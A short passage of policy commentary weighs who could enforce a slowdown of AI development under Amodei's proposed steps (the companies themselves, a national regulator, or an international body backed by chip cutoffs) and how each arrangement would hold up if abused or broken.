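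The first of Amodei's steps gives outsiders information but no authority to stop anyone. The second requires somebody to set the pace and decide when to change it. If the companies do so themselves, they could act as a cartel and keep newcomers out. A national regulator would be more accountable to voters, but could not bind foreign developers. An international body might bind them, though only if governments were willing to cut off chips to a country that broke the agreement.

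If one of these bodies abused its position, the developers would still have their own models, staff and computers. If a developer broke the agreement, its rivals could return to full speed, a threat a central project would never face.
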